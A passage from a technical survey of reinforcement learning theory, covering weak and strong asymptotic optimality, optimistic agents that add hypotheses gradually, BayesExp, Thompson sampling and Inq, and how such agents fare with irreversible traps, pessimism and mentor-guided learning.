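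The second environment is computable even if the agent isn't, because its program needs only to contain the number T and doesn't have to simulate the agent.

Leike stresses that this theorem holds only for deterministic policies, and the example shows how randomness can help. Suppose that at each step t, until it finds something better, an agent independently presses right with probability 1/∛t, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. In the first environment, the gap is at most 5/∛t, which converges to 0. But the probability of three right presses in a row falls only about as fast as 1/t, slowly enough that such runs occur infinitely often with probability 1. Some therefore occur after any given step T, so the agent also finds the change in the second environment.

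The gap averages over the random choices the agent has yet to make, so a small chance of pressing the wrong button adds little to it, even though the agent presses that button infinitely often. A deterministic agent has to plan its exploration, so the gap includes the full loss from that exploration.

### When the agent looks too far ahead

A deterministic agent that explores forever, but less and less often, can still be weakly asymptotically optimal, depending on how far ahead it looks. Lattimore and Hutter show that this approach fails if the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), which makes the agent look further ahead over time. At step 1,000, half of the remaining weight is on rewards from step 2,000 onward, and at step 1,000,000, half is on rewards from step 2,000,000 onward.

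Such an agent cares about changes even when discovering them takes as many steps as it has already lived. Suppose the left button gives ½, the right button gives ¼, and values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the agent presses right from some step t to step 2t, the average gap between the optimal value and its own over the first 2t steps is at least 1/64. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can do this only finitely many times, because otherwise the average gap would not converge to 0.

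The class also contains an environment in which, after that point, one more stretch from t to 2t would make the right button give 1 forever. The agent never discovers this, so its policy is worth at most ½, while pressing right forever is eventually worth at least 5/8.

With a fixed γ of 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99% of the weight, however old the agent is. If the agent explores for 44 steps starting at steps 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on, exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter use this to construct an incomputable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal for every fixed γ above 0. Its bursts of exploration slowly get longer so it can detect ever smaller or later differences.

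Lattimore and Hutter asked for a complete classification of the discount functions that allow weak asymptotic optimality. Leike reports later results by Lattimore that come close to this for deterministic agents. If the effective horizon keeps growing at least in proportion to the agent's age, no deterministic agent can succeed. If it grows steadily but more slowly, BayesExp succeeds, even in random environments.

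Giving up discounting doesn't avoid the problem. One alternative is to sum rewards without discounting and allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. According to Lattimore and Hutter, all their impossibility results still hold in that setting, but the proof that a weakly asymptotically optimal agent exists no longer works. With a fixed γ, weak asymptotic optimality remains a reasonable goal for a deterministic optimist over the class of all computable environments, provided the optimist need not be computable.

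## Can an optimistic agent handle a countable class by adding hypotheses gradually?

An optimist that considers every computable environment at once has no basis for choosing between actions. Sunehag and Hutter therefore have the agent consider only finitely many environments at a time and add the others one by one. They prove that this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the environments are deterministic. Their result for stochastic environments is weaker, although some agents that explore in other ways are weakly asymptotically optimal there too.

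### When to add the next environment

The designer lists the environments, which is possible for any countable class. The agent starts with the first few as its working set. It applies the optimistic rule to this set and deletes environments that its observations contradict, as it would with a finite class. From time to time, it adds the next environment on the list to the set.

An optimistic agent that adds environments too fast spends most of its time testing false ones, but adding them too slowly delays reaching the true one for very long. Sunehag and Hutter time the additions by counting steps of disagreement. A step of disagreement (their term is "ε-inconfidence point") is one where two environments in the working set give values more than ε apart to the policy that the optimistic rule has selected. The designer chooses a budget N(t) that grows without limit, such as √t. At step t, the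 agent adds the next environment only if fewer than N(t) steps of disagreement have occurred so far.

The agent can count the steps on which its own hypotheses disagree, but not its errors, because it doesn't know the true environment.

On the machine from the previous section, the left button always gives 0.9, and the right button gives 0.1 but may switch to 1 for good at some step. An optimist that considered every such step at once pressed right forever. Suppose instead that the list begins with "never changes", followed by "changes at step 1", "changes at step 2" and so on, and that the agent adds the environment at position j at step j². If the button never changes, the agent behaves as follows:

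- At step 4, it adds "changes at step 1" and presses right. The reward of 0.1 refutes every change up to step 4, including those the agent hasn't added yet.
- At step 36, it adds "changes at step 5", the first newcomer that the history doesn't already refute. It presses right again, which refutes every change up to step 36.
- At step 1,444, it adds "changes at step 37" and presses right a third time. The next press comes after more than two million steps.

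The agent loses 2.4 units of reward in its first two million steps. If the button does change at step 20, the press at step 36 gives a reward of 1, and the agent presses right from then on. It adds the true environment only at step 441, but the hypothesis "changes at step 5" makes the same predictions from step 36 onwards.

This agent has no separate exploration phases. It explores whenever a newcomer predicts more reward than the rest of the working set.

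### Why the errors become rare

The proof is simplest for γ = 0, where only the next reward matters and ε can be 0. Suppose the true environment is in the working set, and all environments in the set predict the same reward for the action the agent is about to take. The agent then receives that reward. It was the highest prediction in the set for any action, so it is at least the best reward attainable, and the step is not an error. Errors can therefore occur only at steps of disagreement or before the true environment enters:

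number of errors up to step t ≤ number of steps of disagreement up to step t + C

where C is the number of steps before the true environment enters.

The true environment eventually enters the agent's set. If the agent stopped adding environments, the set would be finite and could only shrink. With γ = 0, every disagreement about the chosen action immediately contradicts at least one environment and removes it, so the number of disagreements would stop growing. The budget would keep growing until it exceeded that number, and the agent would then add another environment.

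Limiting the average number of errors requires one more rule. During a period without contradictions, the count stays below the budget, so the agent adds an environment at every step. After a million such steps, it might have a million environments that later fail one after another. Sunehag and Hutter therefore also stop the agent from adding an environment if it has already introduced more than N(t), including the initial ones. With a budget of √t, the agent has introduced only about 1,000 environments after a million steps, and they can cause only about 1,000 contradictions.

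If N(t)/t converges to 0, this cap makes the share of steps with errors converge to 0 too. The agent is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of deterministic environments that contains the true one, including the class of all computable deterministic environments. No deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal over that class. This agent can't determine when it has found the true environment, so it keeps adding others, which may continue to cause errors at an ever lower rate.

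Sunehag and Hutter state the theorem for γ = 0 and explain in a remark that for larger γ, a newly added hypothesis can change the agent's plan without any contradiction. This is possible because the time-consistency lemma doesn't cover hypotheses that are added later. Errors can therefore occur in the ℓ steps before either a contradiction or an addition, where ℓ is the number of steps that matter at accuracy ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, ℓ is 44, so each added environment accounts for at most 88 errors. With a budget of √t, errors can then occur in about 8.8% of the first million steps (about 88,000 errors) and about 0.28% of the first billion. The share goes to 0 for every ε, and so does the average gap.

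### The price of a slow budget

A budget that grows more slowly allows fewer errors in the long run, but the agent adds the true environment later. Suppose γ = 0 and the true environment is the 20th on the list.

| Budget N(t) | True environment enters at about step | Errors in 1 million steps, at most | Errors in 1 billion steps, at most | Errors in 10 trillion steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
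| √t | 400 | 1,400 | 32,000 | 3.2 million |
| log₂ t | 1.05 million | 1 million | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |

The logarithmic budget has the better bound only after about 1.1 trillion steps. If the agent knew it had found the true environment, it could stop adding others, and there would be no trade-off.

An environment's position on the list is like its prior weight for a Bayesian agent, but the optimist uses it much less efficiently. Suppose the list contains all programs in order of length. A 100-bit program could then be at position 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and with a cap of √t it would enter at about step 10⁶⁰. A Bayesian predictor that gives the same program a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ makes at most about 100 wrong predictions of the next observation if its hypotheses are deterministic. The optimist could add environments faster if those already refuted by the history didn't count towards the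 cap. The proof would still work, since refuted environments can't cause new contradictions, but the agent would have to check an enormous number of programs against its history.

### Why random environments are harder

For random environments, Sunehag and Hutter assume absolute continuity rather than having the agent delete hypotheses. Every hypothesis in the class therefore merges with the truth along the agent's path, as a Bayes mixture containing the true environment does. They also assume that after every history, some hypothesis in the class predicts at least the best attainable value.

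From these assumptions they derive that, with probability 1, the number of ε-errors exceeds the number of steps of disagreement by at most a constant and every hypothesis eventually enters the working set.

The second assumption has to be stronger than stated, because a favorable hypothesis doesn't help if it is always added too late. Suppose γ = 0, the left button always gives 0.5, and the right button always gives 0.8. For each step t, the class contains a belief that puts half its weight on the truth and half on the right button giving 0.8 at step t and 0 at all other steps. This belief expects 0.8 from the right button at step t, but only 0.4 before and after. If the belief is at position 3t on the list, the agent can't add it by step t, since it adds at most one hypothesis per step. The agent therefore presses left forever, and every step is an error even though its hypotheses never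 disagree about the left button. For the theorem to hold, the working set itself must contain a favorable hypothesis at every step from some point on. One belief that stays favorable would be enough.

Even with this correction, the theorem doesn't imply weak asymptotic optimality. Merging guarantees that a new hypothesis eventually stops disagreeing with the rest of the set, but nothing limits how long that takes. Suppose the working set has agreed for so long that steps of disagreement make up almost none of the agent's history. If a hypothesis added at step t then causes disagreement for another t steps, the share of such steps rises to about one half. If this keeps happening, the share never converges to 0, however slowly the budget grows.

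Sunehag and Hutter suggest returning to an agent that deletes implausible hypotheses. A pairwise test like the one in the k-meteorologists problem would limit how much disagreement each new hypothesis can cause. For ten hypotheses with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the pairwise bound allows about 53,000 steps of disagreement, up to a constant factor. If the agent waited until step 5.3 million before adding the tenth hypothesis, these steps would be about 1% of its history. The agent would also have to reduce ε as it added hypotheses. This plan looks workable for γ = 0, but for larger γ it would probably meet the same obstacles as the optimistic version of MERL.

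Sunehag and Hutter left the proof for future work. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) reviews the agents known to be asymptotically optimal and describes optimism as weakly optimal only "in a restricted set of environments". So the proof was apparently still missing five years later.

### Adding state representations instead of environments

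*Competing with an Infinite Set of Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Maillard and colleagues, 2013) also adds hypotheses gradually, and it does give a bound for random environments. It extends the earlier results on finite lists of maps from histories to states to infinite lists, still assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other.

Their algorithm, IBLB (infinite best lower bound), works in episodes that double in length, and it uses k² maps in episode k. When episode 20 begins, after about a million steps, it has 400 maps. Each episode has two phases:

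1. The agent tries every map for the same number of steps, using the optimistic algorithm UCRL2.
2. It picks the map with the highest average reward so far, minus an allowance for uncertainty, and follows the optimistic policy for that map. If the rewards fall too far below that average, it moves on to the next-best map.

The agent is optimistic within each map but cautious when it chooses between maps. With high probability, its regret after T steps is at most on the order of T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, compared with the best policy for any map on the list that gives a Markov decision process. Its average regret per step therefore goes to 0.

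The waiting time also appears here, as an extra term of about 2^√j for the map at position j, or about 1,024 steps for the 100th map. Adding maps faster shortens the wait but raises the exponent of T in the regret bound.

IBLB avoids endless disagreement because a bad map can't use up more than its share of the first phase, and the agent can recover from whatever it does there. The result is stronger than weak asymptotic optimality because it gives a rate, but the constants are large. With five states, two actions, at most ten steps on average between any two states, and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below the trivial value T only after roughly 10¹⁸ steps. For finite lists of maps, Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) reduced the regret to order √T in *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning*.

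### Three agents that use the whole class at once

BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq ("inquisitive reinforcement learner") have guarantees over countable classes of random environments, including all computable ones, without assuming that the agent can recover from mistakes. They don't need a growing working set because their priors give far-fetched hypotheses little weight.

| Agent | How it explores | What converges to 0 | Condition on the effective horizon |
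|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | In bursts, when it expects to learn enough | The average gap, with probability 1 | Grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | By acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis | The expected gap | None |
| Inq | By taking single steps of informative plans at random | The gap itself, with probability 1 | Stays bounded |

A fixed γ satisfies all of these conditions.

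For finite classes, BayesExp drops hypotheses and has an error bound. The version for countable classes keeps them all. As Aslanides describes it, the agent explores for one effective horizon whenever the information it could expect to gain exceeds a threshold. Information gain measures how far the agent's weights on the hypotheses move. If two hypotheses are equally likely and an observation settles which is true, the gain is 1 bit.

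The total information gain the agent can expect is at most the entropy of its prior. If the entropy were 10 bits and the threshold were fixed at 0.1 bits, there would be at most 100 bursts of exploration, averaged over the prior. The actual threshold falls slowly towards 0, so the agent keeps looking for ever smaller amounts of information but spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues credit the proof of weak asymptotic optimality to Lattimore's doctoral thesis in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016).

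In Thompson sampling for general environments, the agent draws an environment, acts as if it were in that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap converges to 0 in every environment of the class, a property they call asymptotic optimality in mean. This property allows large mistakes to recur forever, as long as the probability of making one at step t goes to 0 as t grows.

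Take the machine whose right button may change, with the prior weights from the previous section, and suppose the button never changes. If the agent last pressed right at step 1,000, the changes still possible have a combined weight of about 0.1%. With γ = 0.9 and draws that last 44 steps, tens of thousands of steps usually pass before the agent draws a change that makes it press right again. The chance of such a draw falls after each press but never reaches 0, so these draws occur infinitely often with probability 1.

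The agent then presses right for up to 44 steps, even though the first press refutes the hypothesis it has drawn. After the first press of a full-length burst, the gap is about 7.9. Since this keeps happening, the gap doesn't converge to 0, and the agent isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues prove the same result with a similar example. They leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, although Cohen and colleagues list it as having that property.

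Like an optimistic agent, Thompson sampling can spend many steps searching for a small gain. In an example from Leike and colleagues, with specific numbers added here, one arm gives 0.99, and one of 100 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. With γ = 0.9, a Bayesian agent that considers all 100 equally likely to be the best arm always takes the arm that gives 0.99. Thompson sampling tries about 50 worthless arms on average before it finds the best one. An optimistic agent also searches, because some arm gives 1 under every hypothesis. The best arm gives only 0.01 more per step, so making up the reward lost in the search takes at least 5,000 steps.

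In 2016, nobody knew whether any agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable random environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that an agent called Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal over this class if its effective horizon stays bounded.

Like BayesExp, Inq follows the Bayes-optimal policy when it isn't exploring. To explore, it considers "expeditions", which are plans of m steps that maximize the expected information gain, for every length m. At each step, it considers expeditions that start now and ones that it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the next action of each with probability

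min( 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain )

where η is a constant. The first term ensures that the probabilities never add up to more than 1. At most half of the probability goes to one-step expeditions, a sixth to two-step ones and a twelfth to three-step ones.

Inq doesn't commit to finishing an expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition at random three times in a row, which has a probability of at most (1/36)³, or about 1 in 47,000. This has an advantage over Thompson sampling, despite the apparent waste. Inq can return to the Bayes-optimal policy at every step, so starting an expedition doesn't force it into a long stretch of low reward.

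The proof relies on the prior having finite entropy, which leaves only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues ensure finite entropy by making the weights fall slightly faster with program length than AIXI's do. If expeditions of some length stayed informative, Inq would keep completing them and gain infinite information. So the expected information gain from every expedition must go to 0, and so must the probability of exploring. When even the most informative plan of m steps would give the agent almost no information, its predictions for the next m steps are accurate whatever it does, so the policy that looks best to it is nearly the best one in the true environment.

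Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem covers only deterministic policies, so it doesn't rule out Inq, which chooses its actions partly at random. The result about computable agents doesn't apply either, because Inq isn't computable. Cohen and colleagues suspect, without much confidence, that no agent whose horizon grows without limit can be strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments.

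### A test in grid worlds

Cohen and colleagues compared approximate versions of the three agents in 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids. One cell had a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent entered the cell. The agents used γ = 0.99, planned six steps ahead with 600 simulated futures per decision, and ran in 50 simulations each. Inq's constant η was 1.

In the small grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well. In the large grid, Inq and BayesExp did about equally well, and Inq did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because Thompson sampling often draws an environment whose dispenser is more than six steps away. With no reward within its planning range, it then moves at random, while the other two always have an incentive to visit new cells.

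The experiment provides little evidence about the theorems. A γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, so planning only six steps ahead handicaps every agent, and Thompson sampling's poor result may be due more to that limit than to how it explores. A grid is also an easy case, since good exploration there just means visiting new cells. Inq didn't visibly outperform BayesExp despite its stronger guarantee, and the comparison didn't include an optimistic agent.

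## Is optimism dangerous where mistakes cannot be undone?

It can be, because an optimistic agent needs only one hypothesis that predicts slightly more reward in a situation to enter it, even if it can never leave. The guarantees from the earlier sections don't prevent this, because they compare the agent only with the best policy starting from the history it has already produced. An agent that has ruined its prospects can therefore still meet them.

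### Two doors and a safe button

Marcus Hutter illustrated the problem with a choice between two actions. One leads to heaven, where the agent gets the maximum reward forever, and the other to hell, where it gets the minimum reward forever. The agent doesn't know which is which. Adding a safe option to this example shows what optimism does.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent stands in a room with a button and two doors. Each press of the button gives a reward of 0.9. Behind one door the agent receives 1 at every step and behind the other it receives 0, and it can't come back through either. It has two hypotheses, one for each door being the good one.

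Pressing the button forever is worth 9. Under either hypothesis, one door is worth 10 and the other 0, so the optimist goes through a door at the first step. An averager that gives the hypotheses equal weights values each door at 5, so it stays with the button. It would go through a door only if it were more than 90% sure that door was the one worth 10. A pessimist values each door at 0 and also stays.

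If the optimist picks the wrong door, its gap is 10 at the first step. From then on every policy is worth 0, so the gap is also 0.

| | Optimist | Averager or pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step, worse environment | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reward per step, average of both environments | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Number of ε-errors at ε = 0.5 | At most 1 | Infinite |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal? | Yes | No |
| Strongly asymptotically optimal? | Yes | No |

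For two deterministic hypotheses and ε = 0.1, the error bound is about 46, and the optimist makes at most one error. The guarantees for laws, random environments and growing sets of hypotheses all use the same gap, so the optimist doesn't violate them either. The averager and the pessimist have a gap of 1 at every step, so they fail every guarantee, even though they collect 90% of the maximum reward.

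The odds can be much worse than even. If only one of 1,000 doors is good, the optimist still goes through a door, because under each hypothesis some door is worth 10. If every door is equally likely to be the good one, it ends up in hell with probability 99.9%, and it still makes only one error. It would still go through a door if the button gave 0.99, risking hell for 1% more reward.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticize judging agents by asymptotic optimality, which they classify as a less obvious way of assuming that agents can recover from their errors.

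### Could any agent guarantee a good outcome?

Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that an agent can achieve optimality by destroying itself, and that aiming only for the best sample complexity can therefore be a very bad idea. Their defense is that no agent can guarantee good outcomes in general. Hutter's original example has no safe button, so any first action leads to hell in one of the two environments. Choosing at random doesn't help, since the agent then goes to hell with probability at least ½ in at least one of them.

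This is correct, but it doesn't justify going through a door when there is a safe button. An agent that always presses the button loses 0.1 per step compared with heaven, whichever door is good. No agent can guarantee a smaller loss. If an agent goes through the left door with probability a and the right door with probability b, its long-run losses per step in the two environments add up to

a + b + 0.2 × (1 − a − b)

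which is at least 0.2, so one of the two losses is at least 0.1. An optimist that picks a door at random loses 0.5 per step on average in both environments. So an agent can't guarantee the best outcome here, but it can guarantee a good one, and the optimist doesn't.

Sunehag and Hutter also argue that we should demand rational behavior in addition to error bounds. This demand does not protect an agent from mistakes it cannot undo, because their weaker betting axioms allow the agent to act on its most favorable belief.

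### Why some agents must try every dangerous action

An optimist with two hypotheses may choose the right door, but Cohen and colleagues prove a harsher result about agents with guarantees over all computable environments, including random ones. They assume that the agent's value in the true environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, eventually stays below some level less than 1, which they call the No Heaven assumption. If such an agent is also strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

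An event remains accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable k-step plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For example, a robot might pass the same cliff every day, where driving forward for three steps would have at least a 1% chance of destroying it. According to the theorem, either the robot is eventually destroyed or such situations stop occurring.

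Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program that can't destroy itself, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it became unable to do so. The word seems too strong if a fence is all that stops the agent from destroying itself.

The proof resembles the argument that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal over all computable environments. Suppose the robot drove at the cliff only seven times. It would then also stop at seven in a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth attempt and gives the maximum reward forever after it. There it would keep passing up heaven, so its gap wouldn't converge to 0. (For plans of several steps, the proof proceeds by induction on the length of the plan.)

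So the robot must drive at the cliff infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is 0.

One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but he worried that he might be missing a huge opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump.

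A similar theorem holds for weak asymptotic optimality, except that the dangerous situation must make up a positive share of all time steps. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false. As Leike and colleagues put it, such agents have to explore all the traps because there might be treasure in them. For this reason, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring, which was part of the case for optimism, seems reasonable to Cohen and colleagues.

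### Does the theorem apply to optimists?

This result doesn't apply to an optimistic agent with a finite class of hypotheses, because the proof needs an invented heaven for every plan and every number of attempts, and a finite class can't contain them all. If driving off the cliff is fatal under every remaining hypothesis, and there is something better to do, the agent never drives off it. The danger comes from false hypotheses in the agent's class. It can act on only finitely many of them, but acting on one can be enough to cause a mistake that can't be undone.

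The optimist that adds hypotheses gradually is in a worse position, because it is weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable deterministic environments. Suppose the left button always gives 0.9 and the right button ends all reward forever. If the agent never pressed right, it would see the same history as in an environment where right gives 1 forever. In that environment its gap would be 1 at every step, which weak asymptotic optimality rules out. So the agent must eventually press right. A slower budget for new hypotheses may delay this but can't prevent it.

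### When the guarantees do imply good performance

A small gap implies good overall performance if past mistakes don't reduce what the agent can still attain. The simplest such case is an environment where the best attainable value is the same after every history. Sunehag and Hutter call such an environment safe, and slot machines with fixed payoffs are an example. But the condition is very strict, and even the six-state line fails it, although the agent can always walk back. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the best attainable value in the good environment is about 6.6 at the left end and 10 at the right end.

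Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, give weaker conditions for agents that maximize their long-run average reward without discounting. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy still achieves the best long-run average that was possible from the start. (More precisely, it achieves the same upper limit of the average.)

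They call an environment value-stable if the agent can also catch up quickly. Compare an agent that has taken k arbitrary actions and then learns the truth with one that has acted optimally throughout. In a value-stable environment, for every ε > 0, the first agent has a policy with

P( it falls behind by more than d(k) + nε over the next n steps ) ≤ φ(n)

where d(k)/k goes to 0 as k grows and the sum of φ(n) over all n is finite. The functions d and φ may depend on ε but not on which k actions the agent took.

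Suppose pressing a wrong button at step k locks a machine for √k steps. A mistake at step 1,000,000 then locks it for 1,000 steps, which hardly changes the average reward, so the environment is value-stable. If the button locked the machine for k steps instead, the same mistake would lock it for another million steps and halve the average so far. The average would recover in time, so this environment is recoverable, but an agent that kept testing the button would repeatedly halve its average.

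Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, some policy achieves the best long-run average in all of them. For recoverable environments, they prove only that some policy comes arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often. The agent in the first proof explores somewhat like an optimist, since it tests another hypothesis only if that hypothesis predicts a higher average than its current hypothesis does. Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get back to every state are value-stable, but the room with the two doors is not even recoverable.

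Leike and colleagues use a related condition for discounted rewards. They compare an agent that behaves as badly as possible until step t with one that behaves optimally. An environment is recoverable in their sense if the difference between the most discounted reward each can expect from then on goes to 0 as t grows. In such an environment, any agent whose expected gap from the optimal value goes to 0 has sublinear regret, so its average regret per step also goes to 0.

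This theorem is used for Thompson sampling, but it also covers an optimistic agent with a finite class of deterministic environments, because that agent's gap is 0 from some step on. The theorem requires that the weight of later rewards stay positive and decrease over time, and that the effective horizon grow more slowly than the agent's age.

A fixed γ meets the conditions on discounting but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. On the six-state line, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, being at the wrong end lowers the value by about 0.34 for γ = 0.9, however old the agent is. The loss falls to 0.04 for γ = 0.99 and 0.004 for γ = 0.999. The line is therefore recoverable only if the horizon keeps growing, so that a walk of a few steps matters less and less.

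Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have large regret. Suppose the agent can choose only between the button and a single door, behind which it gets 1 for 30 steps and then nothing forever. With γ = 0.9, entering is worth 9.58 and the button is worth 9. An agent that follows the optimal policy for this γ therefore enters, and over 1,000 steps it collects 30 units of reward when it could have collected about 900. The loss comes from the discount factor, which gives almost no weight to rewards after 30 steps.

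### Ruling out disasters first

Sunehag and Hutter suggest a mixed rule for environments with traps. The agent first rules out every action that leads to disaster under any of its hypotheses, then chooses optimistically among the rest.

This works well in the room with the safe button. If a disaster means that the best attainable value falls below 5, the agent rules out both doors. Now add another button that gives either 0.8 or 0.95 on every press. Under the mixed rule, the agent tries the new button because it may be worth 9.5, and goes back to the old one if it gives 0.8. A purely pessimistic agent never tries it, because in the worst case pressing it once and then going back is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.9, which is less than the 9 from staying with the old button.

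The agent gives up any chance of reaching heaven, and the error bounds apply only to the environments with the excluded actions removed. If no action is safe, the rule excludes every action. Sunehag and Hutter note that in the original heaven-and-hell example the agent would have to consider both actions again.

The rule also lets any hypothesis, however implausible, exclude an action. Over the class of all computable environments, every action leads to endless zero reward under some hypothesis, so the rule excludes every action. Even a single far-fetched hypothesis can do great harm. For example, an agent with the mixed rule would obey the threat of the "hell" environment behind the dogmatic prior, which an optimist ignores.

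### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, restrict the veto to plausible hypotheses. Their agent was directly inspired by Sunehag and Hutter's optimist, with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. After a history h, it follows

argmax over π of [ min over ν in M_β(h) of V(π, ν, h) ]

The agent forms M_β(h) by adding hypotheses, most probable first, until their total posterior probability exceeds β. With β = 0.95, it guards against the worst case among hypotheses that together have more than 95% of the posterior probability.

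A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand over individual decisions to a mentor, such as a human. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor's policy from its posterior beliefs. It asks the mentor to act if the drawn policy's value in the drawn environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is 0.

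In the room with the two doors, the pessimist's scaled value is 0.9. Suppose the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to go left, go right or press the button, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2. In one draw in three, the drawn mentor chooses the door that is good in the drawn environment, which is worth 1. The agent then asks if the random amount is below the difference of 0.1. This happens in 5% of these cases, so the agent asks at about one step in 60. A mentor who knows the good door takes the agent to heaven. If the mentor presses the button, the agent concludes that it has nothing to gain from asking again and stays with the button.

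(Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum, so the bad door would have to give slightly more than 0.)

They prove that the agent's policy eventually has at least as high a value as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to 0. The agent can also surpass the mentor. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½, the agent learns to choose 1 more than half the time.

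Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any event E that isn't too hard to compute, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1−β) / (c·w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. The constant c depends on a second environment, which is identical to the true one until E happens and then gives no reward forever. It is the ratio of that environment's weight to w(μ).

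The two environments make the same predictions until E happens, so no evidence can distinguish them before then. If β is close enough to 1, the second environment probably stays among the hypotheses that the agent guards against, and causing E then has a worst-case value of 0. The proof that asymptotically optimal agents try everything uses an invented heaven in the same way. In a rich class of environments, an untested action may lead to heaven or to a value of 0, so how an agent treats untested actions depends on which possibility its decision rule considers.

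The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. But β may have to be extremely high. With w(μ) = 0.01 and c = 0.1, a probability of 99% requires β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the weight of the true environment rises before the agent takes over.

The agent is intractable except for very simple classes, and its performance guarantees don't specify how long it takes to reach the mentor's level. It also does nothing to prevent a disaster that the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter still prefer a mentor who acts to one who only watches and intervenes. People may avoid a complicated and fatal sequence of actions because it would never occur to them, yet fail to recognize the danger when a machine begins it.

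Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, Mentee, which maximizes expected value in a Bayes mixture rather than being pessimistic. It leaves all exploration to the mentor, whom it asks more often when it expects to learn more. If its effective horizon stays bounded, it also comes to perform at least as well as the mentor while asking less and less. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

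### How often must the agent ask for help?

An agent that always asks its mentor for help is as safe as the mentor but of little use. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how rarely an agent can ask and still be safe. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over T steps. They prove that, in general, an agent whose rate of asking goes to 0 is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

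They get a positive result by adding two assumptions. One is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. The other is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, the class may be one where a learner who sees the mentor's choice after each guess makes at most a fixed number of wrong guesses. Under these assumptions, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over all T steps goes to 0 as T grows, and so does the fraction of steps on which it asks the mentor for help.

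The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also have to earn reward, in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states where some mistakes cannot be undone. A standard learner proposes an action at each step. If the agent has a record of the mentor taking that action in a sufficiently similar state, it usually follows the proposal. Otherwise it asks the mentor what to do and does it. To train the learner, the agent also asks at random times.

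Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and goes their own way. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. A catastrophe can cost at most the reward of all T steps, so if the total extra risk shrinks as T grows, the regret grows more slowly than T. Ignoring logarithms and constants, both the regret and the number of questions are at most on the order of

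T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. For n = 1 and a million steps, this is about 32,000, or 3% of the steps. For n = 10 it is about 530,000, or 53%, and it falls to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to observe the whole state and judge perfectly how similar two states are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. They expect an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

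They also describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy for finitely many states and hypotheses. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent can do as well as the best policy in the long run, even if the mentor is mediocre. The agent needs the mentor only to show which actions are safe, and can learn for itself which of those are good.

### Optimism between hypotheses and pessimism within them

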